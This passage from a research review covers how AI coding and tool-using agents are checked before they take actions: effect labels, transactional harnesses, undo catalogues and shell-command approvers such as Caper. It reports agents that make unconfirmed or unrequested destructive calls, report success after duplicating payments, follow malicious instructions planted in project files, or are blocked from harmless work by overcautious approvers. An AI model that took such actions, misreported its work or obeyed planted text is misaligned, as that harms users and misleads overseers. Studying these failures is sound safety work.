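The same software generated the training tasks and the familiar test tasks, so the 99% result mostly shows that the model learned those kinds of task. The held-out test mixes nine familiar kinds of task with eight new ones, so its overall result overstates how much the model improved on new kinds. Average success rose from 46% to over 99% on the familiar kinds, but only from 57% to about 60% on the new ones.

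Some of the remaining errors were unrelated to effect classes. When two contacts shared a first name, the trained model never asked which one the user meant, and in one version it invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. When two events had the same title, it also deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 tasks. A label can show that deleting an event requires confirmation, but it can't identify which event the user means.

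### Confirmation with unfamiliar tools

Training made the model less careful in the shop. In 547 tasks, it made seven purchases, cancellations or refunds without confirmation before training and 24 afterwards. In some purchases, it paid without asking, then paid again when the simulated user objected to the wording of its answer. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the increase to the model having learned to confirm calls to particular office tools rather than destructive calls in general.

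The researchers tried to fix this by adding each tool's effect class to its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office training examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference that chance could explain, and the untrained model had made only seven. The share of purchases that the model made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Because the researchers changed the labels and the names together, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

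Three other small models showed the same pattern. They made one or two unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before training and 6 to 45 afterwards. All four models have at most four billion parameters, so larger ones may generalise better.

### Showing labels to more models

In a second paper, *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested a wider range of models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test in which models operate simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a trading account. Its usual scoring compares the final state with the correct one, so an agent loses no points for deleting a file and then recreating it. An agent that stops to ask permission fails that step, because the simulated user never replies.

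CAREFUL-Bench adds effect labels to the test's 128 functions. Kovalenko and Redchych ran each function in the simulators and compared the state before and after. They found that 79 functions only read and 49 could write, and they repeated the writes to see which were idempotent. Deciding which writes were destructive took judgement, so the two authors and two language models labelled them separately.

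All four labelers agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. In one disagreement, the models counted overwriting a file as deleting data and the authors didn't. The final list includes the 24 writes that at least one of the four considered destructive. This choice greatly affects the counts. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls according to one author's labels and 201 according to the final list. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but an approver using the final list would stop many more calls.

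The study tested 11 open models with up to eight billion parameters and two commercial ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the 200 basic conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B scored highest under the usual scoring, at 77.0%. When unrequested destructive calls and repeated writes also counted as failures, its score fell to 62.5%. Sonnet, which made 17 unrequested destructive calls compared with Llama-xLAM-2-8B's 48, fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. Such calls were especially common when the researchers withheld a function the task needed, because models often used a destructive one instead.

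Kovalenko and Redchych then showed eight of the models the labels in MCP's format. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.9 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. However, the study didn't tell the models to use the labels. Telling them to ask before calling any tool marked destructive might have worked better, but this wasn't tested.

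A further experiment added a simulated user who answered questions. Of the 800 conversations across all four categories of the test, 712 required at least one destructive call. Haiku completed six of these with every destructive call confirmed, and no other model completed more than one. The simulated user had already requested these actions, however, and nobody had told the models to confirm them. Some real users would still want to be asked, as most participants in Yan's study did before an agent sent anything. The unrequested calls are better evidence of danger, because no reading of the user's request would justify them.

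### Holding irreversible calls until the work is complete

If models make little use of labels, the harness can act on the labels instead. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe software that sits between the agent and its tools and groups related calls into a transaction, a set of changes that should succeed or fail together. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails, the email should never go out.

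For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies the tool's effect class, the resources it touches and how to undo a call. The effect class determines how Atomix handles a call.

| Effect class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserve a hotel | Atomix runs it at once | Atomix runs a compensating call, such as a cancellation |
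| Bufferable | Write a local file | Atomix stores the change for later | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Send an email | Atomix holds the call and returns a message that it is queued | Atomix never sends it |

Because other agents may be working on the same booking, Atomix completes a transaction only when no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. It restarts the transaction if something the agent read has since changed.

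In one experiment, an agent tried to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because a tool had failed or timed out, or because the system had chosen a different plan. Atomix let none through. A system that only compensated for failures afterwards let 400 through, since it could not unsend them. In a parallel test, every system delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not succeed by blocking everything.

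Two older designs also stopped all 500 invalid emails once the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. Atomix's advantage in this test was that it needed less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 30 to 50.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. In another test, it completed all 22 transactions that broke a rule about what the result should be. With a check added just before completion, it completed none of them. An approver could review the transaction at the same point and see everything the agent had prepared before any irreversible call ran.

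### What wrong labels cost

Atomix relies entirely on the adapters being right. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. They also tested four kinds of error in separate sets of 200 trials.

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials | Does it fail safely? |
|---|---|---|
| It lists more resources than the tool touches | No harm | Yes, though agents may wait longer |
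| It lists too few resources | 66 broken invariants | No |
| It gives the wrong effect class | 17 leaked irreversible actions | No |
| It omits the compensating call | 35 leaked irreversible actions | No, but Atomix raises an alert |

An invariant is a rule that should always hold, such as "nobody modifies a cancelled order." Suppose one agent cancels an order while another changes its delivery address, and the second tool's adapter lists only the address. Atomix detects no overlap between the two calls and allows both. If the adapter had listed the whole order, Atomix would have treated the calls as a conflict.

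Declaring too many effects is safe because it can only add false conflicts, but those conflicts make agents wait. In a version that treated the whole system as a single resource, the average wait per task rose from 45 milliseconds with four agents to about 2.4 seconds with 64, even though the agents were working on different things.

The same resource can also have several names, such as two paths to one file. In a test, the software missed 12 of 28 conflicts when it compared names as plain text. When it converted the names to a standard form before comparing them, it caught all 28 with no false alarms.

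These failure rates depend heavily on the tests. A misclassified email does no harm if the transaction succeeds, because it would have gone out anyway. Leaks should therefore be rarer where transactions rarely fail. The direction of each error is more informative than its rate, because understating what a tool touches allows harm, whereas overstating it slows the work down.

### Writes with an uncertain outcome

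A correct label may not be enough when an agent doesn't know whether a call worked, as with the interrupted invoice payment described earlier. EffectWorld's tools don't time out, so it doesn't test this.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate a write. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated the write in only 0.5% of cases when they could immediately check whether the first attempt had worked. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network had delivered the request twice. The agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so a user who relied on their reports would usually miss the problem.

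More careful checking can't solve this completely. Suppose an agent waits ten minutes after a payment request times out, checks the account and finds no payment. The request may be lost, or it may arrive a minute later, and the account looks the same in both cases. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one write unless there is a limit on how long a request can take to arrive.

With an idempotency key, an agent can retry a request without guessing whether the first attempt went through. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the request and reuses it for any retry. If the service has already seen the identifier, it doesn't repeat the payment. In Li's experiments, offering a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, and did better than waiting as long as an hour when some requests had very long delays. The agents generally used keys when a tool offered them, and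 the choice of harness made little difference, so the remedy depends mainly on the companies that build the tools.

### Blocking calls that are hard to reverse

Atomix delays an irreversible call until the rest of the work is done. POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks calls that it can't find a good way to reverse. It uses a hand-written catalogue of how to undo each tool's changes, along with a record of the current state. A language model can draft entries, but POLAR doesn't use them until a curator approves them.

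When an agent proposes a call, POLAR searches the catalogue for calls that would undo it. Each undoing step gets a score from 0 to 1. If a step only partly makes up for the change, its score is:

score = confidence in the entry × (1 − loss)

Suppose an agent tries to book a flight that it could later cancel for a fee. If the curator is fully confident in the entry and sets the loss at 0.3, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. This is below POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so POLAR blocks the booking. If undoing an action takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score among them, because one failed step is enough to prevent recovery.

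If an entry is missing, POLAR finds no way to undo the call and wrongly blocks it. POLAR misses the danger when an entry wrongly lists a call as reversible. Even a correct entry doesn't record whether the user wanted the action, so POLAR may block a booking that the user explicitly requested.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models acting as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, five of the six did worse. The shop score of gpt-oss-120B, the largest open model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One likely reason is that shop customers often ask for irreversible actions, such as cancelling an order, and the agent cannot do its job when POLAR blocks them.

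The task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of searching for a way to undo a call from that of blocking more calls, which might also help a weak agent that makes many mistakes. POLAR can also ask the user for confirmation instead of refusing a call. That mode might suit the shop better, but Kang and colleagues report comparative scores only for blocking.

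### Giving each call only the permissions it needs

All these systems need someone to describe each tool correctly. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead derive part of the description from the tool's code. Their prototype, built at Brown University, then gives each call only the permissions that the user's task requires, a principle called least authority.

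One of their examples is a tool described as only writing text to a file. It also sends the length of that text to a statistics service. A program analyses the tool's code and lists both effects. A policy might allow writing inside the project folder but forbid network access because the project's code is confidential. When the agent calls the tool, software on the user's side compares the policy with the list of effects and blocks the call.

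Code analysis alone would have to block all file writes, because it can establish that the tool can write to a file but not which file the agent will choose. The developer therefore wraps the write in a small sandbox, a piece of code that checks the actual path against the policy when the call runs. The analysis confirms that the developer has used the sandbox and hasn't changed its settings.

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on three scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful version. In one, the agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project on GitHub. This is harmless if the file contains ordinary settings but harmful if it contains a secret key. The prototype handled all six cases correctly. Code analysis alone handled five correctly, and a single fixed sandbox for all the tools handled three, the same number as no protection.

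This experiment demonstrates the idea but doesn't estimate how often it works. The researchers assumed that the prototype already had the right policy for every call, including whether the settings file contained a secret. They also replayed recorded tool calls, so no agent could respond to a block by trying another approach. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. It can restrict which websites a tool contacts, but it can't distinguish reading a post on a site from publishing one.

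### What simulated tools leave out

A simulated service has only the effects that its programmers gave it. In the simulators behind CAREFUL-Bench, placing a stock order doesn't take money from the account, and contacting customer support changes nothing. Comparing the state before and after a call would therefore class contacting customer support as a read. Kovalenko and Redchych could use human judgement to correct such cases because they had only 128 functions.

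Simulated users are also easier to satisfy than real ones. In EffectWorld, the simulated user confirms every proposal it recognises, even one to delete the wrong event. In CAREFUL-Bench, the simulated user approves an email to the wrong recipient as long as sending an email was part of the task. Both studies can therefore measure whether an agent asks for approval, but not whether asking would prevent a mistake.

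Another difficulty is that researchers have to choose how often failures occur. When Mohammadi and colleagues made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%, agents using Atomix completed 57% of simulated shop tasks cleanly, while agents without any recovery system completed none. They describe this failure rate as a stress test rather than an estimate of real conditions. With no failures, agents completed 6 of 10 tasks with Atomix and 5 of 10 without a recovery system, but ten tasks are too few to establish a difference.

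Undoing a change can also be harder than a catalogue suggests. POLAR finds a sequence of calls that should reverse an action, but it doesn't run them before approving the action. A real airline might refuse a refund, or the fare might have gone up by the time the agent tries to rebook.

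## Experiments on approving a command from its text or from its observed effects

The systems in the previous section need someone to describe each tool before an agent uses it. A single description is of little use for a shell, which can run any program on the computer. If it covered the worst possible command, the approver would ask for permission even when the agent only wanted to list a folder. Coding agents do much of their work in a shell, so their approvers have to judge each command separately. They can base that judgment on the command's text, a model's prediction of its effects, or its observed effects in a trial run.

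### Judging the text

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built an approver for shell commands that works mainly from fixed rules. It sees the command and a few facts about file paths, but not the user's request or the conversation. It first rewrites the command in a standard form, so that different spellings of the same command get the same treatment. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

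score = w₁ × type + w₂ × paths + w₃ × patterns + w₄ × structure

"Type" is the kind of operation, such as reading a file or gaining higher privileges. "Paths" depends on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them. "Patterns" compares the command with 139 known dangerous forms, and "structure" checks for arrangements such as one program passing text to another, which then runs it. The weights add up to 1.

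CARE allows a command with a low total score and denies one with a high total score. It sends the cases in between to a language model, unless a rule gives strong grounds for denial. For example, reading a system file that names the Linux version scores low, while adding a line to a system startup file scores high. Reading a file of secrets also scores high, because reading is enough to expose them.

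Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands not used to tune it, 220 of them dangerous and 329 safe. They compared it with guardrail models, which are language models trained to detect text that breaks a safety policy.

| Approver | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |
| A general coding model asked to judge | 67.3% | 11.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% |
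| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 30.0% | 1.8% |

CARE missed 53 dangerous commands and blocked three safe ones. It called its language model for only 23 commands, so a decision took 2.3 milliseconds on average. The guardrail models were at a disadvantage because their developers designed them to check the content of conversations, not shell commands.

False blocks add up over a longer task. In a test with 300 harmless tasks of up to five turns each, an agent solved 65.3% both with no approver and with CARE, which refused four commands. With Granite Guardian, which refused 529 commands, the agent solved 49.3%.

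CARE did less well on 123 published attack scripts that its rules did not draw on. A list of 22 simple patterns beat it there on a score that combines missed dangers and false blocks.

The larger limitation is that every command in these detection tests has one fixed label. The safe commands include everyday uses of "make" and "pip", which installs Python packages, and both can run code that doesn't appear in the command. The tests therefore measure only how well an approver recognises commands that are dangerous as written, not what happens when a command runs a dangerous file.

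### Predicting the effects

An approver can also have a model predict a command's effects before deciding whether to allow it. The idea goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test agents. Building a real environment for every test takes a lot of work, so ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools. The model reads a tool's description and the agent's call, then writes a plausible result. When the agent has finished, another model reads the whole exchange and rates how risky the agent's actions were.

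The emulator has no information about the computer the agent will eventually work on. Lin and Milani Fard (2025), in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, give the example of a user who asks the agent to find and stop the five programs using the most processor time. The emulator returns invented programs with random identification numbers, so the safety rating is based on programs that don't exist, while the real list might include the user's database.

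Lin and Milani Fard propose running the agent's initial read-only actions on the user's computer and recording the results. A language model decides whether each action is read-only, using the tool's label if it has one. The emulator handles the first action that might change something and every action after it, and it can use the recorded results. In the example, the system would list the programs that are actually running and only emulate stopping them.

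This takes fewer resources than copying the whole environment, but it relies heavily on the model that sorts the actions. If that model mistakes a command that deletes files for a read, the system deletes the files while testing whether the agent is safe. Lin and Milani Fard also assume that read-only actions are safe, but they acknowledge that this is not always true, since a read can reveal a password.

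In the experiment, describing the risks first evidently helped a model judge whether agent sessions were risky, but this doesn't establish that the real results help. On R-Judge, a set of 162 sessions, the model was right in 54.9% of cases when it saw only the session. Its accuracy rose to 69.1% or 73.5% when another model first wrote a description of the risks, depending on which model wrote it, and to 75.3% with the descriptions that come with R-Judge. The software that wrote the descriptions could not yet take in results from a real environment, so the comparison didn't test the feature that distinguishes the design. According to the abstract, that feature makes the descriptions more accurate, but according to the conclusion, experiments to isolate its effect are still to come.

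### Running the command first

Caper, the approver that Wu and colleagues built, runs each shell command before deciding about it. The agent works in a container, and each command goes through five steps:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The agent doesn't see the command's output yet.
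3. Caper condenses the trace into a short effects report.
4. A language model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It decides to allow or block the command and gives a reason.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

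The third step is needed because most of a trace is irrelevant. Programs look up language settings, load shared code and check the same files repeatedly. Caper removes the accesses that the shell and the tracer always make, then keeps three kinds of event: lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to a network, and output. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. For output and connections, it lists the files that the same process had already read, because the output or connection may carry data from them. It also records any read of a password file or private key, even if nothing follows. In the SABER tests described below, the typical report was 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the trace.

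In one recorded case, an agent ran a script that came with the project and whose name suggested that it checked the project's dependencies. The script changed no files, so comparing the files before and after would have revealed nothing. The effects report listed a read of ".env", where developers commonly keep passwords, followed by some output and attempts to reach three network addresses. The approver blocked the command because a dependency check doesn't need the passwords.

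The report describes what happened, but the model still has to judge whether the user would mind. Its instructions are to treat everything in the report as evidence, never as an instruction, and not to conclude that a command is safe because the report contains no network activity.

The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The model's decision takes about three seconds with or without the report. The cost of the models for a whole task rises from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents, so most of the expense comes from using a capable model as the approver.

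### Two sets of test tasks

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The larger is SABER, which Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, created to measure what coding agents do to a project and not just whether they refuse dangerous requests. Each task gives the agent a project with source code, settings and a history, along with a request from a user. The danger comes from one of three sources:

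- A file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions.
- The request is ordinary, but the agent may choose a risky way to carry it out, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do.
- Something in the project, such as a comment or a settings file, indicates that it would be unsafe to carry out the request directly.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without an approver, and even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did harm in 54.7% of runs. The models did worst when the project contained the warning, with harm in 82.5% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the agent did no harm but failed or refused without good reason, so they aren't comparable with the rates for Caper. DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 79.6% of the runs that counted, or about 69% of all runs. Wu and colleagues measured 52.7% for the same model after correcting the scoring, as described earlier, and keeping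 only the 682 of the 716 tasks that need just a shell.

The corrections could have favoured Caper, because its designers made them after examining their own runs. But the corrections lowered every system's harm rate, by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points, and Caper had the lowest rate with or without them. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the other systems' rates ranged from 16.0% to 23.4%.

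The smaller set, YoloFS-Ext, tests whether an approver can detect harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which a routine tool secretly damages a project. Wu and colleagues took 13 of these projects and rewrote the tools. In each of the resulting 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as formatting the code or running the tests, with a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The harmful step is hidden at one of the four depths described earlier, from a readable script to a compiled program.

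Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except for the tool's code, which does only the requested job in the twin. Blocking the tool in a twin counts as a false block. An approver that has no information about the tool's code or effects can't tell the two versions apart, so it should block the tool about equally often in both.

A program scores these tasks by checking whether the protected file is intact, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Two language models also read each tool's full code and a record of what it changed, and agreed with every label. But Caper and this test have the same designers, and the tasks are the kind that a trial run handles best, because all the harm is local and immediate and nobody is trying to deceive Caper in particular.

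### Harm and false blocks

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems: CARE, three guardrail models, YoloFS (a file system that lets an agent undo its changes) and Auto Mode (the automatic approver in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent). GLM-5.3-Flash did the tasks throughout. The first two columns of figures give the share of tasks that ended in harm, and the last two give the share of YoloFS-Ext tasks in which the approver blocked the tool's command.

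| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmful tool blocked | Safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
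| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Caper's harm rate on SABER was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six existing systems. On YoloFS-Ext it was 7.8%, compared with 35.3% to 94.1%. This may be because the five approvers that work from text blocked harmful tools and their safe twins at almost the same rate, as shown in the last two columns. CARE caught three-quarters of the dangerous commands in its own test but blocked 2% of the harmful tools here, because a command such as "make go" contains nothing for its rules to match.

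TS-Guard is a guardrail model that scores each proposed call using the request and the earlier conversation. More tasks ended in harm with it than with no approver. It blocked 39% of all the commands it saw on YoloFS-Ext, but rarely the harmful ones. Harm may have increased because TS-Guard often stopped the agent from inspecting a tool before running it, a precaution that sometimes worked.

Caper has a low harm rate on SABER, but the agent also completes fewer tasks safely with it, which the table doesn't show. With no approver, the agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks and declined or paused in time in another 9.1%. With Caper, it safely completed 48.6% and declined or paused in time in 19.1%. The share of runs that ended neither in harm nor in one of these safe outcomes rose from about 14% to about 26%. This increase in runs without a useful result is equal to most of the drop in harmful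 runs. The tradeoff is good if the harm prevented is a leaked password, but poor if it is the loss of a file that the user could easily restore.

The false-block rate of 1.0% comes from a single false block among the 102 twins and counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked that command in 87 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, but it blocked at least one command in 107. On SABER, it blocked nearly a quarter of all commands and at least one command in 79% of tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so the results don't show how many of those blocks were necessary. A developer using Caper could therefore see far more than one false block per hundred commands.

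Chance is unlikely to explain Caper's lead, even though each system attempted each task only once and agents don't behave identically every time. The 95% interval for Caper's harm rate on SABER is 5.0% to 9.1%, compared with 12.2% to 18.0% for Auto Mode, the best of the existing systems. The intervals for YoloFS-Ext are probably too narrow, because the 102 tasks come from only 13 projects and an approver that misjudges one version of a project may well misjudge the others.

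The systems also ran in different harnesses. Auto Mode and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while Caper and the other approvers ran in the simpler harness that comes with SABER. When Hu and colleagues tested 13 models in three harnesses, the average harm rate varied only between 67.8% and 70.5%, but the share of runs in which the agent made no progress was about twice as high in two of the harnesses as in the third. The harness could therefore account for a difference of a few points in harm rate, or a larger difference in completed tasks.

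To remove this difference, Wu and colleagues also installed Caper inside Claude Code in place of Auto Mode's classifier, the model that makes its decisions. With Caper making the decisions, 10.0% of the SABER tasks ended in harm instead of 14.8%, and only 6.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks did, compared with 62.7% under Auto Mode. The intervals for SABER overlap slightly, but the difference on YoloFS-Ext is clear. Both set-ups used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the approver. This makes the comparison fair, but Anthropic would use a different model for Auto Mode, so the 14.8% is not an error rate for Anthropic's product.

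The comparisons with the guardrail models are less evenly matched. Two of those models have only 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, and a more capable model might have done better with the same text. Measuring what the effects report contributes requires keeping the model fixed and changing only its input.

### The contribution of the effects report

Wu and colleagues did this in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system at a time. They ran it on YoloFS-Ext and used the same approver model in every row but the last two.

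| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the text of changed files | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Weaker approver: the dialogue | 25.5% | 53.9% |
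| Weaker approver: the dialogue and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

A capable model given only text, including the full dialogue, kept harm to 17.6%, far below any of the existing systems. It did so by blocking commands too readily, including 61.8% of the harmless twins. It blocked 83% of the twins whose tool was a compiled program, apparently because it couldn't read the program's code. Adding a report of observed effects cut false blocks to 1.0% and also reduced harm. Since the model and dialogue were the same, the report must account for the difference.

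The most informative comparison is between predicted and observed effects. The model made its predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. Harm fell to 3.9%, which is no worse than with observed effects, since the difference is four tasks out of 102. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of predictions. An approver that reads that a tool "probably" only formats the code may still block the command.

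This explanation is convincing for compiled programs, which the model could not read. With predicted effects, the approver blocked all of their twins. The explanation is less convincing for the readable scripts. The model could have read each script in full and worked out what it would do, yet the approver still blocked 46% of their twins. Either the predictions were vaguer than necessary or the approver gave them too little weight. A better predictor, or an approver that gives clear predictions more weight, might therefore avoid many of these false blocks without a trial run. The experiment can't rule this out because it used only one model and one way of asking for predictions.

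The amount of detail in the report also matters. When Wu and colleagues left out the text of changed files, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and the whole increase came from tools that overwrote a file. A deletion is obvious without the text, but an approver that learns only that "app.js" shrank from 29 bytes to 11 can't tell whether the file was tidied or destroyed.

The approver did best when it saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request. Harm fell to 1.0% and false blocks to zero. This result raises doubts about the test as much as it supports Caper. Without the request, an approver shouldn't be able to tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, but YoloFS-Ext doesn't require that distinction. Its harmful tools destroy files unrelated to the job and often leave a comment such as "// removed" in their place.

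Wu and colleagues also left out 39 candidate tasks in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the request asked for the move. Excluding these tasks makes the labels more reliable, but it removes cases where the approver would have had to consider what the user wanted. SABER contains more such cases, and Caper's advantage there is smaller. Because the ablation covers only YoloFS-Ext, it is unclear how much of the improvement on SABER comes from the report and how much from a strong approver.

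With the weaker approver, the report reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The rise is eight tasks and could be chance, but the report did not make this model safer in the experiment. Without the report, the model blocked more than half of the twins, so it probably stopped many dangerous tools through a general tendency to block. The report seems to have removed that tendency, but the model didn't always recognise the damage that the report described. An organisation that switches to a cheaper approver can't assume that better evidence will make up for the weaker model, and it would notice the drop in false blocks long before it noticed the missed dangers.

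### Undoing changes afterwards

If software can restore a snapshot, the harness could let every command run and leave the checking until later. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *GoEX*, before most of the systems described here existed. They argue that people find it hard to judge code before it runs and much easier to judge the result. Their system therefore carries out an agent's actions and lets the user undo them. For example, it could save a copy of an email before deleting it.

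Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For those, Patil and colleagues fall back on limiting in advance how much damage the agent can do, which they call "damage confinement". A user might let the agent read emails but not send them, or let it order a pizza but not use a bank account. The user still has to decide which actions to allow, but does so beforehand.

YoloFS applies the idea to files. Zhong and colleagues first collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Of the reports that specified whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People tend to report disasters more than near misses, so these shares don't represent ordinary use, but they indicate that undo would often have been useful.

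With YoloFS, the agent works on a staged version of the files, and the originals stay unchanged until the user accepts the edits. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and can return to any earlier point. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together, which reduces the number of prompts. In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often.

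Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks with hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them. One tool copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes at the final review.

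In the tests by Wu and colleagues, 35.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm with YoloFS. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs, and three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. An agent can repair damage if it looks at it and concludes that something is wrong, but the agent that chose a command tends to see the command's effects as part of the plan. Caper gives much the same evidence to a separate model before the change becomes permanent.

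The comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage, however, because Wu and colleagues reproduced the summaries and undo commands inside a container, blocked nothing, and judged the files before the user's review. The 35.3% therefore measures how often an agent fails to correct itself, and it isn't far from the three in 11 that Zhong and colleagues found. Neither experiment measured how carefully people read a long list of changes, which affects how many of the remaining cases a user would catch.

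### Why a disclosed secret stays disclosed

On SABER, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approver. The difference is well within the range of chance, and the harnesses differed. Still, the result suggests that undoing changes helped little on SABER, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to secrets.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't affect a copy of a password that a command has already sent to another computer. The owner can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password, but that is a separate action and may come too late. There is no equivalent fix for leaked data such as a customer's medical history.

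A secret can also leak even when the command makes no network connection. When a command prints a password file, the harness adds the output to the conversation for the model to read. If the model runs on another company's computers, as many do, the password has left the user's machine. Restoring the files doesn't remove the password from the conversation, and the model may repeat it in a later call.

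For this reason, an approver has to deal with secrets before anyone receives them. YoloFS, as Zhong and colleagues designed it, asks the user when a program tries to open a sensitive file. By default, it asks before a command reads anything in the user's home directory, where people usually keep their keys. The question names the file, so the user doesn't have to work out what a complicated command might do. The version Wu and colleagues tested didn't include these questions.

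Caper lets the command read the file but holds back the output until the approver has decided. If the approver blocks the command, neither the output nor the changed files reach the agent. The effects report includes the kind of secret the command read or printed but never its value, so the approver doesn't learn the password from it either. Of the SABER tasks that involve information leaks, 4.3% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 23.9% with YoloFS and 27.2% with no approver.

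### Where trial runs stop working

Holding back a secret works only because the trial run has no network, but many ordinary commands need one, such as those that download a software package. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved sites, since the downloaded files stay in the container and are deleted with everything else in it if the approver blocks the command. They also suggest passing other requests to a stand-in that records them and returns a placeholder, so that the approver can see what the command tried to send. But a command that depends on the real response may stop at that point or do something different, in which case the report would not show what the command does in practice.

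SABER has a similar limitation. It simulates the network services its tasks use, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that its containers don't reproduce a cloud provider's permissions, services that run for months or systems that many people share. The results are therefore strong evidence about local files but much weaker evidence about an agent that manages a company's servers. For actions on those servers, the methods in the previous section, such as holding an irreversible call until the rest of the work is complete, are more promising than a trial run.

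Finally, a report describes a single run, and a tool may behave differently at another time of day, with other data or on a computer with a network connection. This matters less within a session, because Caper keeps the exact changes that the approver judged and tests the command again if the agent repeats it. It matters more when someone relies on the result elsewhere. For example, a script that only creates a few files in the container may do more when a colleague runs it on a server with access to the production database. Similarly, if a user tells the harness to always allow a command after a harmless trial, later runs go ahead based on a report about a workspace that may have changed since.

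## How deployed coding agents approve actions automatically

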